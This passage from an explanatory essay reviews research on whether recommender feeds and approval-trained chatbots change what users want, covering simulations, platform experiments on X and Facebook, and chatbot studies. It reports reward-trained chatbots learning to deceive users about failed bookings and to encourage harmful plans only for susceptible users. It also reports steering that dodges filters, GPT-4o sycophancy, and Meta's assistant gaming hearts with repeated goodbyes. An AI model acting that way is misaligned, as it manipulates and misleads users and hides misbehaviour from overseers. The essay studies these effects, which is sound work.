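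The comparison isn't perfect, since centrists also start with different tastes. A more direct test would retrain the recommender in a simulation without the polarization rule. Kasirzadeh and Evans use this comparison to define exploiting user tampering, but they don't report such a run. Still, the recommender probably wouldn't spend a quarter of the session on the articles a user is least likely to click if this didn't increase later clicks.

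Kasirzadeh and Evans compare the learned policy's total reward with that of a much simpler policy, which recommends at random for the first ten articles and then sticks with whichever source has brought the most clicks per recommendation. The simpler policy earned about as much, even though it polarizes only by accident. They find it worrying that training still kept arriving at the polarizing policy.

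There are two reasons to be careful with that conclusion. First, ten random recommendations include about three from the opposing side, so the crude policy also polarizes its users and benefits from doing so. Second, Kasirzadeh and Evans deliberately chose a basic form of Q-learning that provably converges on the best policy given enough training, so it will end up with the polarizing policy even if that policy is only slightly better. Commercial recommenders that use reinforcement learning mostly rely on deep neural networks, which lack that guarantee. Kasirzadeh and Evans avoided these networks because they might have settled on a good harmless policy and missed a better harmful one. The experiment therefore shows that an algorithm with this guarantee finds the strategy in a small simulation. It is much less clear how often an industrial system would find it among millions of videos, with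 users who can close the app after a few recommendations they dislike.

Carroll and colleagues (2022) also trained recommenders on simulated users with changeable preferences, mainly to develop ways of measuring and penalizing the changes.

### When different simulated users give different answers

The polarizing strategy works only because, in this simulation, opposing articles strengthen a user's existing leaning. If those articles had made users more moderate, showing them early would have reduced clicks both immediately and later. Other simulations make different assumptions about users, so their results differ.

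*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) models a feed that shows people content matching their current opinions, on the assumption that this maximizes engagement. In 200 simulation runs, each with 100 users over 30 steps, matching content pushes users towards extreme opinions, and mixing in more varied content weakens the effect. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, by contrast, disagreement makes people more extreme.

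*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who deliberately reject some recommendations to limit how far their opinions drift. Under some conditions, they do better than users who respond passively. Trying to change users like these would benefit a recommender less.

Some simulations also make manipulation the algorithm's stated objective, so there is nothing for it to discover. *Coevolution of Opinion Dynamics and Recommendation System* (2024), for example, uses reinforcement learning to manipulate simulated opinions. This can show how effectively an algorithm steers people when it is trained to, but not whether an algorithm trained only for clicks would start steering them.

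### Users played by language models

Since about 2023, researchers have increasingly used language models to simulate users. They describe a person in a prompt, show the model a post or a product, and ask how that person would respond. Because no equation specifies how opinions change, this method seems to avoid the objection that the effect is built into the simulation.

*Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi et al., 2026) simulated 100 such users discussing remote work. Each user had a stance between −1 and 1 and a level of stubbornness. At each of 200 steps, one user wrote a post, and everyone who received it could revise their stance. Without recommendations, posts reached only the writer's contacts. With recommendations, the software either added 200 connections at the start or showed each post to four extra people.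 It favoured pairs of users with many contacts in common or, in another version, pairs who were close in the network and held similar opinions.

Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues measured polarization as the variance of the users' stances, which can be at most 1 on this scale. Over ten runs, it averaged 0.64 without recommendations and was 0.05 to 0.12 higher with them. Some of the increase probably came from users seeing more posts. When they stopped each simulation at the same number of exposures, the averages with recommendations were between 0.68 and 0.72.

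The experiment is evidence that recommendations influence simulated users. But the recommender followed fixed rules and received no reward, so the experiment couldn't test whether an algorithm would learn to polarize people.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, did use recommenders that learn from users' choices. They simulated 5,000 shoppers for office products and 20,000 for toys and games over 15 cycles. In each cycle, every shopper chose one item from a list, and the recommender then trained on those choices. A language model periodically rewrote each shopper's profile to reflect recent choices, so the shoppers' tastes could develop. The range of items shoppers saw narrowed less with recommenders that generate a code for the next item than with older designs that score items one by one.

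Those measurements concern the variety of items offered, which can shrink even if preferences don't change. A feed that correctly learns that someone wants only fountain pens will show her a narrow range of products. The recommenders also learned from past choices and had no long-term reward, so their training did little to favor cultivating a taste to increase later sales.

Small choices in the prompt can greatly affect the results. *SimTok* (Sukiennik, Wang and colleagues, 2025) simulated 20 users of a short-video feed who received five videos per round. When the prompt gave each user a reason for watching, such as escapism or looking for information, the variety of videos fell sharply in the early rounds and then partly recovered. When the prompt gave each user a personality instead, variety fell sharply and stayed low.

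A direct test would reward a recommender for long-term engagement from users simulated by language models, then measure what those users want. Two studies from 2026 do part of this. In *PolicySim*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) let an algorithm learn from its effects on simulated social media users, but they rewarded it for bringing people with opposing views into contact or for limiting misinformation. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains a recommender on the reactions of a simulated user. Its reward is the predicted response of a particular person with a fixed history, so it measures engagement, not changes in taste. Researchers have also trained chatbots on simulated feedback, as in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024).

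Even a direct test would be only as good as its simulated users are realistic. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 language models with 341 people from an earlier experiment. Those people had rated how much they believed a statement about immigration or about oil and fuel, seen other participants' ratings, and had a chance to revise their own. Each model received a participant's demographic details and personality scores and went through the same steps. The models changed their ratings more than the people did. For 11 of the 12, the changes also followed other participants' opinions more closely than people's did, and for 8 of those 11 the difference was statistically significant. The experiment measured beliefs rather than preferences, and newer models may imitate people better. But a simulation with users based on models like these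 would probably exaggerate how easily a feed can sway people.

Simulated engagement can also be misleading. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) describes simulated users, run by language models, who keep browsing pages of items that don't match their stated tastes when the prompt tells them to be very active. A recommender trained on such users could appear to have broadened their interests when the users were only following that instruction.

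Language models sometimes react against opposing views, much as Kasirzadeh and Evans's partisans do. In tests of three models, Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues found that after a message from the other side, simulated users moved further towards their own side in 27% to 40% of cases, depending on the model, although nobody had written a rule to make them do so. But the conformity that Proma and colleagues found would favour a different strategy. If users mostly move towards whatever they see, a feed could strengthen a left-wing user's leaning by showing her left-wing articles from the start, with no need to show her right-wing articles first.

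## Do real recommender systems change what their users want?

In the essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell writes that social media algorithms designed to maximize clicks "learn to manipulate humans to make them more predictable in their clicking behaviour", rather than only fitting recommendations to people's preferences. He adds, more cautiously, that this may be contributing to polarization and extremism in many countries. The only source he cites for the claim about manipulation is a 2019 *Wired* opinion article he wrote with Olaf Groth and Mark Nitzberg.

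Theory and simulations make the claim plausible for a system with a long horizon, but Russell is describing feeds that people actually use. For him to be right, those feeds must change people, the changes must bring in more clicks, and the feeds must have learned to cause the changes because they bring in more clicks. He also says the changes make people more predictable. But people become more predictable as they find out what they like, so a measured rise in predictability would not by itself show that their preferences had shifted.

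A platform could test Russell's claim by randomly assigning new users to two versions of its feed, one trained to maximize clicks over several months and the other trained to maximize only the next click. Researchers would later train a new prediction model on the same amount of data from each group and compare how well it predicted each group's clicks. The model would have to be new because a feed's own predictions improve as it gathers data, even if its users don't change. Researchers would also have to keep track of people who quit. If the model predicted both groups equally well, that would be strong evidence against the claim for that platform.

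Nobody seems to have published such a test. *Limits of Predictability in Top-N Recommendation* (2023) found very little research on how predictable the users of recommender systems are. It describes one study of electronic purchase records, which found that people's visits to merchants were hard to predict in the short run but regular in the long run. Shopping habits can evidently become regular without a social media feed, so records showing that a platform's users became more regular would be weak evidence, on their own, that the platform caused the change.

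Twitter once had some of what was needed to test properly whether its recommender changed what users wanted. In a long-running experiment, it kept a random group of users, including nearly two million daily active accounts, on a chronological feed with no personalization. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) compared this group with users on the personalized feed to work out whose posts the algorithm spread, and found that in six of seven countries the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. Comparing the same two groups could also have shown whether personalized ranking makes people more predictable, but the study didn't measure changes in users' preferences.

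Other experiments provide evidence about the first part of Russell's claim, that feeds change people at all. Most of the large ones measured political opinions.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, users of X, formerly Twitter, could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid American users to stay on one of the two feeds, chosen at random, for about seven weeks that summer. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed before the study and 3,759 the algorithmic one. Some people in each group were assigned to switch, so the study could measure the effects of both turning the algorithm on and turning it off.

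| Outcome | Effect of switching the algorithm on (percentage points) | Effect of switching it off (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Thinks the criminal investigations into Donald Trump are unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

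All four effects of switching on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching off are. But the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval is 0.7 to 8.7 points for policy priorities and 1.8 to 13 points for Zelensky. Party identification and hostility to the other party did not change detectably in either experiment.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference between the two columns to the accounts that people follow. The algorithm showed users more posts from conservatives and political activists, and less than half as many from news organizations. Some people who were new to it began following conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feed too. Gauthier and colleagues calculated that, after the experiment, posts from conservative accounts would be 60% more common in the chronological feeds of participants who had spent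 the seven weeks on the algorithm. People who have used the algorithm for years presumably follow such accounts already, so their feed changes less when they switch it off than a new user's does when they switch it on.

This explanation fits the data well, but nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. The evidence that opinions would not have reverted comes partly from a different group, the users who started on the algorithm. Users who had already chosen the chronological feed were somewhat older and better educated and relied on X more for news. Adjusting for such traits did not remove the difference in results between the groups, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, might account for some of it. The study also had no later survey, so the new follows are better evidence of a lasting effect than the opinions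 are.

Policy priorities are the opinions in the table closest to preferences, because they concern what people want the government to deal with. But even these can change because of beliefs. A user who sees many posts about crime may rank it higher because she thinks there is more of it. Views of the Trump investigations and of Zelensky depend even more on what people think has happened. The survey did not separate beliefs from preferences, so it shows that the feed influenced opinions, but not that it changed underlying values.

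The results are also a rough check on the simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, which assumes that articles from the other side harden a partisan's views. On X, the algorithm raised the conservative share of the political posts that Democrats saw from 5.4% to 9.3%, but their opinions hardly moved in either direction. Republicans and Independents appear to account for most of the overall effect. The sample was too small to compare the groups reliably, but nothing in it supports the simulation's assumption.

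### The null results on Facebook and Instagram

Three years before the X experiment, Meta worked with outside academics on a series of experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. The researchers recruited users through invitations at the top of their feeds and surveyed them up to five times. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) moved consenting users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. Over three months, these users saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. They did not change significantly in how polarized they were on issues, how they felt about the other party or how much they knew about politics.

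Some of these results surprised the researchers, who had predicted that people on chronological feeds would know less about the campaign and participate less in politics, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. They concluded that the findings "rule out even modest effects", as quoted in Reason's *Our News Feeds Ourselves* (2023). That conclusion is reasonable for removing the algorithm from established users' feeds for three months, but the findings don't show how the algorithm affected those users when they first joined. On X, too, removing the algorithm had no measurable effect.

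A second experiment from the series tested the effect of echo chambers directly. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, moved posts from friends, pages and groups on a user's own political side far down the feed. Such posts made up 53.7% of what the control group saw, while in the treated group the share fell to 36.2% and stayed near that level for three months. Among the 23,377 participants, the change had no detectable effect on any of eight attitude measures, including ideological extremity, feelings about the parties and belief in false claims. The researchers measured attitudes while the altered feed was still running, so the study did not test whether any effect would last after it ended.

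Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more (a standard deviation measures how much people's answers typically vary). Switching on X's algorithm moved an index of all the questions about policy and current news by 0.12 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21. The Facebook study could therefore have missed an effect only slightly smaller than the estimate for X, so the two results conflict less than they appear to. The two experiments also changed people's feeds in opposite directions. Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content because they thought increasing it would be harder to justify ethically, so they did not test the change that most worries critics of echo chambers.

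Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) criticized the baseline of the Meta experiments in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*. They pointed out that Facebook had made temporary emergency changes to its algorithm after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. University College Dublin, where one of the critics works, reported 63 such changes from around the start of November 2020. The critics were mainly concerned with what Guess and colleagues had concluded about misinformation, but the changes also matter for the findings on attitudes. Part of the experiment compared the chronological feed with an unusually cautious algorithm, and an ordinary one might have affected attitudes more.

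*A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization* (Savchuk, 2023) describes four studies from the project, covering tens of thousands of users. None found that changing the feed significantly affected political attitudes. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared Twitter's two timelines and found that the news in people's feeds changed quickly and substantially, while their self-reported attitudes stayed largely stable.

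Experiments that assign individual users to different feeds also miss any effect that ranking has on everyone at once. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post learn from ranked feeds which messages spread, and that this gradually changes which posts are available to read. A person with a chronological feed still reads posts that other people wrote with the algorithm in mind. If this effect is large, the difference between users with ranked and chronological feeds understates the algorithm's effect on both groups.

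A change in how separated the sides of a debate are across a network does not necessarily mean that any participant's preferences have changed. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) found that a chronological feed consistently made debate less segregated, whereas Gauthier and colleagues had found no effect on individuals' polarization.

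### Slanted videos and hostile posts

Researchers can test which part of a feed matters by changing its contents themselves, instead of comparing a company's algorithm with no algorithm. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a website that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people. In the first three, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more, each from a list of four recommendations. A balanced list had two videos on the same side as the one just watched and two on the other side, while a slanted list had three on the same side.

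The slant clearly affected what people watched. Compared with balanced lists, slanted lists lowered the share of liberal videos that conservatives chose by 12 percentage points and raised the share that liberals chose by 6 points. But picking at random would have shifted the share by about 12 points, because the slanted lists held more videos from one side. The slanted lists could therefore have changed what people chose without changing their preferences.

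Slanted lists barely changed attitudes. In one of the three experiments, they made conservatives 0.03 more conservative on a scale from 0 to 1 and shifted moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05. Nearly all the other effects on attitudes were indistinguishable from zero, although the experiments were large enough to detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04. The videos themselves could persuade people, since moderates came away with different opinions depending on whether their first video was liberal or conservative. In the fourth experiment, participants couldn't choose their videos. Some watched a sequence that became steadily more extreme, but this didn't shift their attitudes substantially either.

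Liu and colleagues were responding to claims that YouTube radicalizes people en masse, and their results are good evidence against rapid mass radicalization. They are much weaker evidence against Russell's claim, which concerns algorithms that pursue a long-term objective. Participants spent an average of 23 minutes on the site and answered the final questions straight afterwards. The researchers also decided how to slant the lists, rather than leaving this to a learning algorithm. Liu and colleagues say that the effects could differ with long exposure or for a small group of vulnerable viewers.

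Moving hostile posts down people's feeds did affect their feelings. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024; published in *Science* in 2025) studied 1,256 X users during the summer of the 2024 US election campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds as they loaded. A language model scored each political post for eight features, including animosity towards the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts that showed at least four. After three days with unaltered feeds, one experiment moved flagged posts down the feed for a week and another added extra ones.

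Moving the hostile posts down the feed cut participants' exposure to them by 91%. The next day, these participants rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer than the control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100. Raising exposure by 23% made ratings 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues calculate that shifts of this size correspond to three years or more of the long-term trend in American attitudes. In surveys inside the feed, people also reported more anger and sadness when they saw more of these posts, but this effect had disappeared by the final survey. The researchers did not check whether the warmth lasted longer than a day.

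An outside researcher, commenting for Science Media Centre Spain, thought these findings help reconcile the earlier ones, because changing how much people see of each political side often does little, while changing how much hostility they see has a measurable effect. The researcher also cautioned that the study took place at a heated moment and among people whose feeds were already full of politics. The finding concerns emotion, and people can feel warmer towards Republicans without changing which policies they want.

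### Ratings, music and shopping

Recommender systems were influencing people's choices of films and products long before anyone worried about them polarizing voters. In *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) ran three laboratory experiments on the predicted ratings that many services display. Participants saw a rating that supposedly came from a recommender system, and in the first two experiments they then watched a television programme and rated it.

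People's own ratings moved towards the displayed number. The shift was proportional to how far the researchers had altered the number, and it depended on how reliable people thought the system was, so they were not just repeating a number they had just seen. Adomavicius and colleagues take this as evidence that people construct preferences on the spot and use the displayed rating as a starting point. But participants gave their ratings immediately after watching, so the experiments can't show whether someone who rated a comedy too highly would choose a similar one a month later. Without that evidence, it is doubtful that her taste changed rather than just her report of it.

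A later paper by the same team, *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2019), examines ways of displaying ratings that reduce the distortion. If changing the display can remove much of the effect, that would also suggest the displayed rating was distorting people's judgement of a programme more than changing what they like.

A longer study, *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners* (Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo, 2022), followed 110 people in Italy, Spain and Portugal who knew little electronic music. After four weeks with no recommendations, the participants received a three-minute mix every weekday for four weeks. Half heard a different genre of electronic music each day, and the other half heard only trance. They all answered the last questionnaire four weeks after the final mix.

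Porcaro and colleagues report that varied recommendations made listeners more open to electronic music and may have had long-term effects on their attitudes. The varied group was also more curious: in a typical session, 15 of its members went on to open the day's playlist, compared with 9 in the trance group. The study comes about as close as any of the experiments to measuring taste itself, and its follow-up was longer than most. But total exposure was only an hour, and every group received recommendations, so the study can't show what effect either kind had compared with none.

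*A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes an experiment by Liang and Willemsen in which four random groups of Spotify users spent six weeks with a tool for exploring new genres. Nudging made them explore more at first, but the effect gradually shrank. Some change in their listening profiles remained. Because these profiles record behaviour, that change could reflect a new taste or just the addition of a few new artists to what they usually play.

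Recommendations often change which films people watch and which products they buy by giving them information. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022) reports a field experiment on MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films without hosting them. The study treats viewers as uncertain how much they would enjoy each film and examines how recommendations affect what they watch. A woman who watches a Danish thriller because the site predicts she'll like it may have wanted a good thriller all along. The furniture shop Wayfair showed 95% of its customers personalized recommendations and the rest a list of popular items. According to the survey, the personalized recommendations led people to search more and made them more likely to buy, but these customers may have found suitable furniture sooner without any change in their tastes.

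### Whether changing people paid off

The evidence so far doesn't show whether a platform would gain from the changes. But the experiments on political content also measured how much people used the platforms, which allows a rough comparison.

| Change to the feed | Effect on people's attitudes | Effect on use |
|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues: algorithm on | More conservative opinions | Engagement up by 0.14 standard deviations |
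| Gauthier and colleagues: algorithm off | None detected | Small fall in engagement, not significant |
| Guess and colleagues: algorithm off | None detected | Substantially less time on the platforms |
| Liu and colleagues: slanted lists for moderates after a liberal video (third experiment) | None detected | 7.3 more minutes |
| Liu and colleagues: slanted lists for moderates after a conservative video (first experiment) | None detected | 4.9 fewer minutes |
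| Piccardi and colleagues: fewer or more hostile posts | About 2 degrees warmer or colder | None detected |

Changes in attitudes and changes in use mostly didn't occur together. Facebook and Instagram users spent much less time on the platforms without the algorithm, but their opinions didn't change, so the algorithm had held their attention in ways that didn't depend on those opinions. Piccardi and colleagues changed how people felt about the other party, but visits, reposts and likes didn't change significantly. A larger study might find a small effect on use, since most of the differences were in the expected direction. On this evidence, though, making users more hostile would have done little to increase their use of a feed.

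Only the first row shows both a shift in opinion and a rise in engagement, and the shift may not have caused the rise. The average post in X's algorithmic feed had about 13,200 likes, compared with 2,800 in the chronological feed, and posts from entertainment accounts were a fifth more common. People may have used X more because the feed was more fun. To test whether the change in opinion itself increased engagement, Gauthier and colleagues could have put everyone on the same feed after the seven weeks and compared how much each group used X. Even then, a difference could come from the accounts people had started following during the experiment rather than from their changed opinions.

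Influencing users' choices sometimes works against the platform's interests. The survey describes a reading app whose designers encouraged people to try books outside their preferred genres, for instance by telling them how popular a book was with other readers. People chose a wider range of books but spent less time on the app. In the music study, listeners who heard only trance gave somewhat higher ratings than those who heard varied mixes, although the difference was too small to be sure of. If it is real, a recommender rewarded for ratings would have played everyone trance instead of the varied mixes that could have widened their taste.

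No one has tested on real users whether feeds influence people because the algorithm is rewarded for doing so. Liu, Piccardi and their colleagues set the rankings by hand, and the experiments on X, Facebook and Instagram compared a company's algorithm with a feed that had none. X's conservative tilt may not come from a learned strategy. Conservative posts might simply attract more clicks, or the company might have preferred them, and Gauthier and colleagues note that their results depend on what the platform's owner wants.

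The ratings experiments come closest to Russell's idea that a system can do better by making people predictable. As an invented example, suppose a viewer would give a programme 3 stars if she saw no prediction. The system shows her a prediction of 4, which raises her rating to 3.4. Its error falls from 1 star to 0.6, although it has learned nothing about her. Adomavicius and colleagues say their findings affect measures of recommender performance, among other things, and a company that judged its system by such ratings would overestimate how well it knew its customers. But the laboratory participants saw numbers that researchers had chosen, and no algorithm learned to exploit the effect. A feed that ranks posts by expected clicks usually doesn't show users its predictions, so it would have to make users predictable in some other way.

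## Do chatbots trained on people's approval change the people who use them?

Unlike a feed, which selects from items that other people made, a chatbot writes a new reply for each person. It can agree with, flatter or argue with that person, and companies train chatbots partly on how much people like the replies. Three companies have described what happened when they gave real users' approval or engagement more influence over a chatbot's replies.

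### How approval becomes a reward

A chatbot starts as a language model trained to predict text. A common next step is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which paid raters compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns from their choices to predict which reply a rater would prefer. The company then trains the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

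According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues examined ratings published by Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, and found that raters were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs. Training on such choices can teach a chatbot sycophancy, meaning that it agrees with people or flatters them whether or not they are right. But *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cautions that most of the evidence for this link is observational and often can't separate the effect of the reward model from that of the training algorithm.

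Replacing human raters with software doesn't necessarily help. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports an experiment in which an automated judge scored the replies. When the judge's instructions equated being supportive with validating the user, training made the chatbot agree with users more.

Companies can also train chatbots on ratings from the users themselves, such as a thumbs up. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues point out that a chatbot usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge its reply, so training can find only tricks that work on raters in general. But a user has often told the chatbot a good deal about herself, so training can find tricks that work on people like her. She also rates the reply after reading it, so even a chatbot trained to earn one thumbs up at a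 time could gain by using the reply to change her mind.

Other companies reward replies that keep people talking. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how this was done at Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters. The researchers tried three signs of a successful reply: the user sent further messages, didn't ask for a different reply, or gave a high star rating. A reward model trained on such signs scored several candidate replies, and the app sent the highest-scoring one. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, this made conversations up to 70% longer and raised the share of users who came back by more than 30%. The language model that wrote the candidates stayed the same, so the whole gain came from choosing among its replies.

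### Singling out the people it works on

Williams and colleagues tested what a chatbot would learn if approval from users were its only reward. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. In each round, the researchers collected conversations and retrained the chatbot on those with especially good or bad ratings. They wrote four kinds of scenario in which they expected trouble.

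| Situation | What simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-style chat wants to do something harmful | Support for the plan | To encourage it and leave out the risks |
| A user wants a booking, but the booking tool fails | Not hearing about an error | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| A user can't decide whether to try something harmful | Their own good experience after going ahead | To play down the harms, so that more users went ahead |
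| A user asks about politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

These behaviours emerged within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as it continued. Nobody had asked for them, and the original model had mostly behaved well, although it was already quick to agree about politics. Larger models from Google's Gemma family also became more harmful after the same training. Within the simulation, this is strong evidence that reward caused the chatbots' behaviour.

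Much of what the chatbots learned doesn't count as changing anyone's preferences, though. In the therapy and political conversations, the simulated users already had the wish or opinion that the chatbot endorsed. When the chatbot claimed that a failed booking had succeeded, it deceived users about a fact. It did gain by changing users' choices when it talked them out of booking and when it encouraged undecided users to go ahead with a harmful act. But it did so partly by changing their beliefs, either by casting doubt on the trip or by omitting bad consequences. Williams and colleagues also concede that the scenario with undecided users is unrealistic, because those who went ahead with the harmful act had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation accordingly.

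Not everyone in a therapy-style chat would reward encouragement to do something harmful, so the researchers repeated that part of the experiment with a group of users in which only 2% would. The chatbot could read background about each user, which described the susceptible ones as gullible or too dependent on it and the others as independent. It learned to encourage harmful plans with the susceptible users and to give everyone else appropriate advice. The result held even when the background didn't describe the susceptible users as gullible.

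A company that looked only at averages would probably miss this. The chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users did no worse than the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, because those tests don't recreate the users with whom it misbehaves.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, even when safety examples made up three quarters of the data. It did improve the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those scores would have thought the problem was shrinking.

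The second remedy was to have another language model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but none of the four versions tested was clearly the best. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter identified harmful replies well and removed many of them, but the borderline cases it let through could still teach the chatbot to behave badly.

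The simulation provides little evidence about slow changes in what people want, because its conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. When the researchers trained over as many as ten steps, training became unstable and the chatbot behaved no worse than with a short horizon. Better training methods might well give a different result. The simulated users were language models, and the researchers decided what those users would reward. For evidence from real people, the researchers cite a study by Wen and colleagues from about the same time, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead evaluators about factual and coding questions. That study concerns beliefs about whether an answer is correct rather than what people want, and its setting had much lower stakes.

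### Hearts, thumbs and the withdrawn update

Meta has since tested rewards based on feedback from real users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart that people can attach to a reply from the company's assistant, Meta AI. Only about one reply in a thousand gets one. The researchers chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. They trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with two others, for helpfulness and safety. They then trained three versions of the chatbot, giving hearts no weight in the first, a small weight in the second and three times that weight in the third.

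Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions of the chatbot. The version that gave hearts the most weight received 28% more of them than the version that gave them no weight, or about 1.28 per thousand replies instead of 1. The biggest increases came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, it asked about half as many follow-up questions, and its helpfulness score fell by 16%.

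It also started saying goodbye too often. People tend to give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average reply to have one. The share of replies with the word rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the chatbot said goodbye repeatedly to users who hadn't finished. As a rough calculation, if an additional 2.1% of replies contain "bye" and each is twice as likely to earn a heart, hearts rise by only about 2%. Most of the increase in hearts probably came from other changes, such as the warmer tone.

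All of this could happen without any change in what users want. The chatbot may have learned what they already liked and when they tend to press the button. But the experiment shows that training on users' reactions can noticeably change how a widely used chatbot treats people, and that some of the change improves the measure more than it helps them.

OpenAI had a more public failure with its chatbot ChatGPT when it released an update to the model GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's instructions late on 27 April to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

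The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, including newer data and changes to how the model used memory, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said user feedback can favour agreeable replies and had probably amplified the problem. OpenAI didn't publish a comparison with the same update without the new reward, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery the new reward caused.

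Like the reward, OpenAI's tests before the release relied too much on users' approval, which is a poor way to find faults in a model that has learned to please people. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because the users' response was positive.

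In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people tire of, but it is less clearly a remedy for lasting influence, because a system optimized for long-term satisfaction can do better by changing what satisfies people. OpenAI did not report whether its users' preferences had changed, and the update was available for only a few days.

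### What flattery does to people

Researchers have studied the effects on people separately, mostly by instructing a chatbot to flatter users instead of training it on approval. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how common flattery is. On questions asking for advice, 11 leading models endorsed the user's past or planned actions about 48% more often than people did. In a set of disputes where members of an online forum had judged the user to be in the wrong, the models endorsed the user's behaviour 51% of the time.

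They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot endorsed the actions of half the participants but not the others. Those it endorsed felt about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

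These results fit either a change in beliefs or a change in preferences. Someone who has become convinced that she did nothing wrong has less reason to apologize, even if she cares about her friend as much as before. The other chatbot disapproved of what participants had done, so part of the gap may come from criticism making people more willing to apologize. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral comparison, because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. They also measured everything directly after the conversation. A flattering chatbot could also affect what someone does without changing her wishes, if a friend would have persuaded her to apologize.

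Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed people for longer and compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. All three chatbots used the same OpenAI model, but the researchers ran each of the neutral chatbot's replies through the model again to remove any leftover affirmation.

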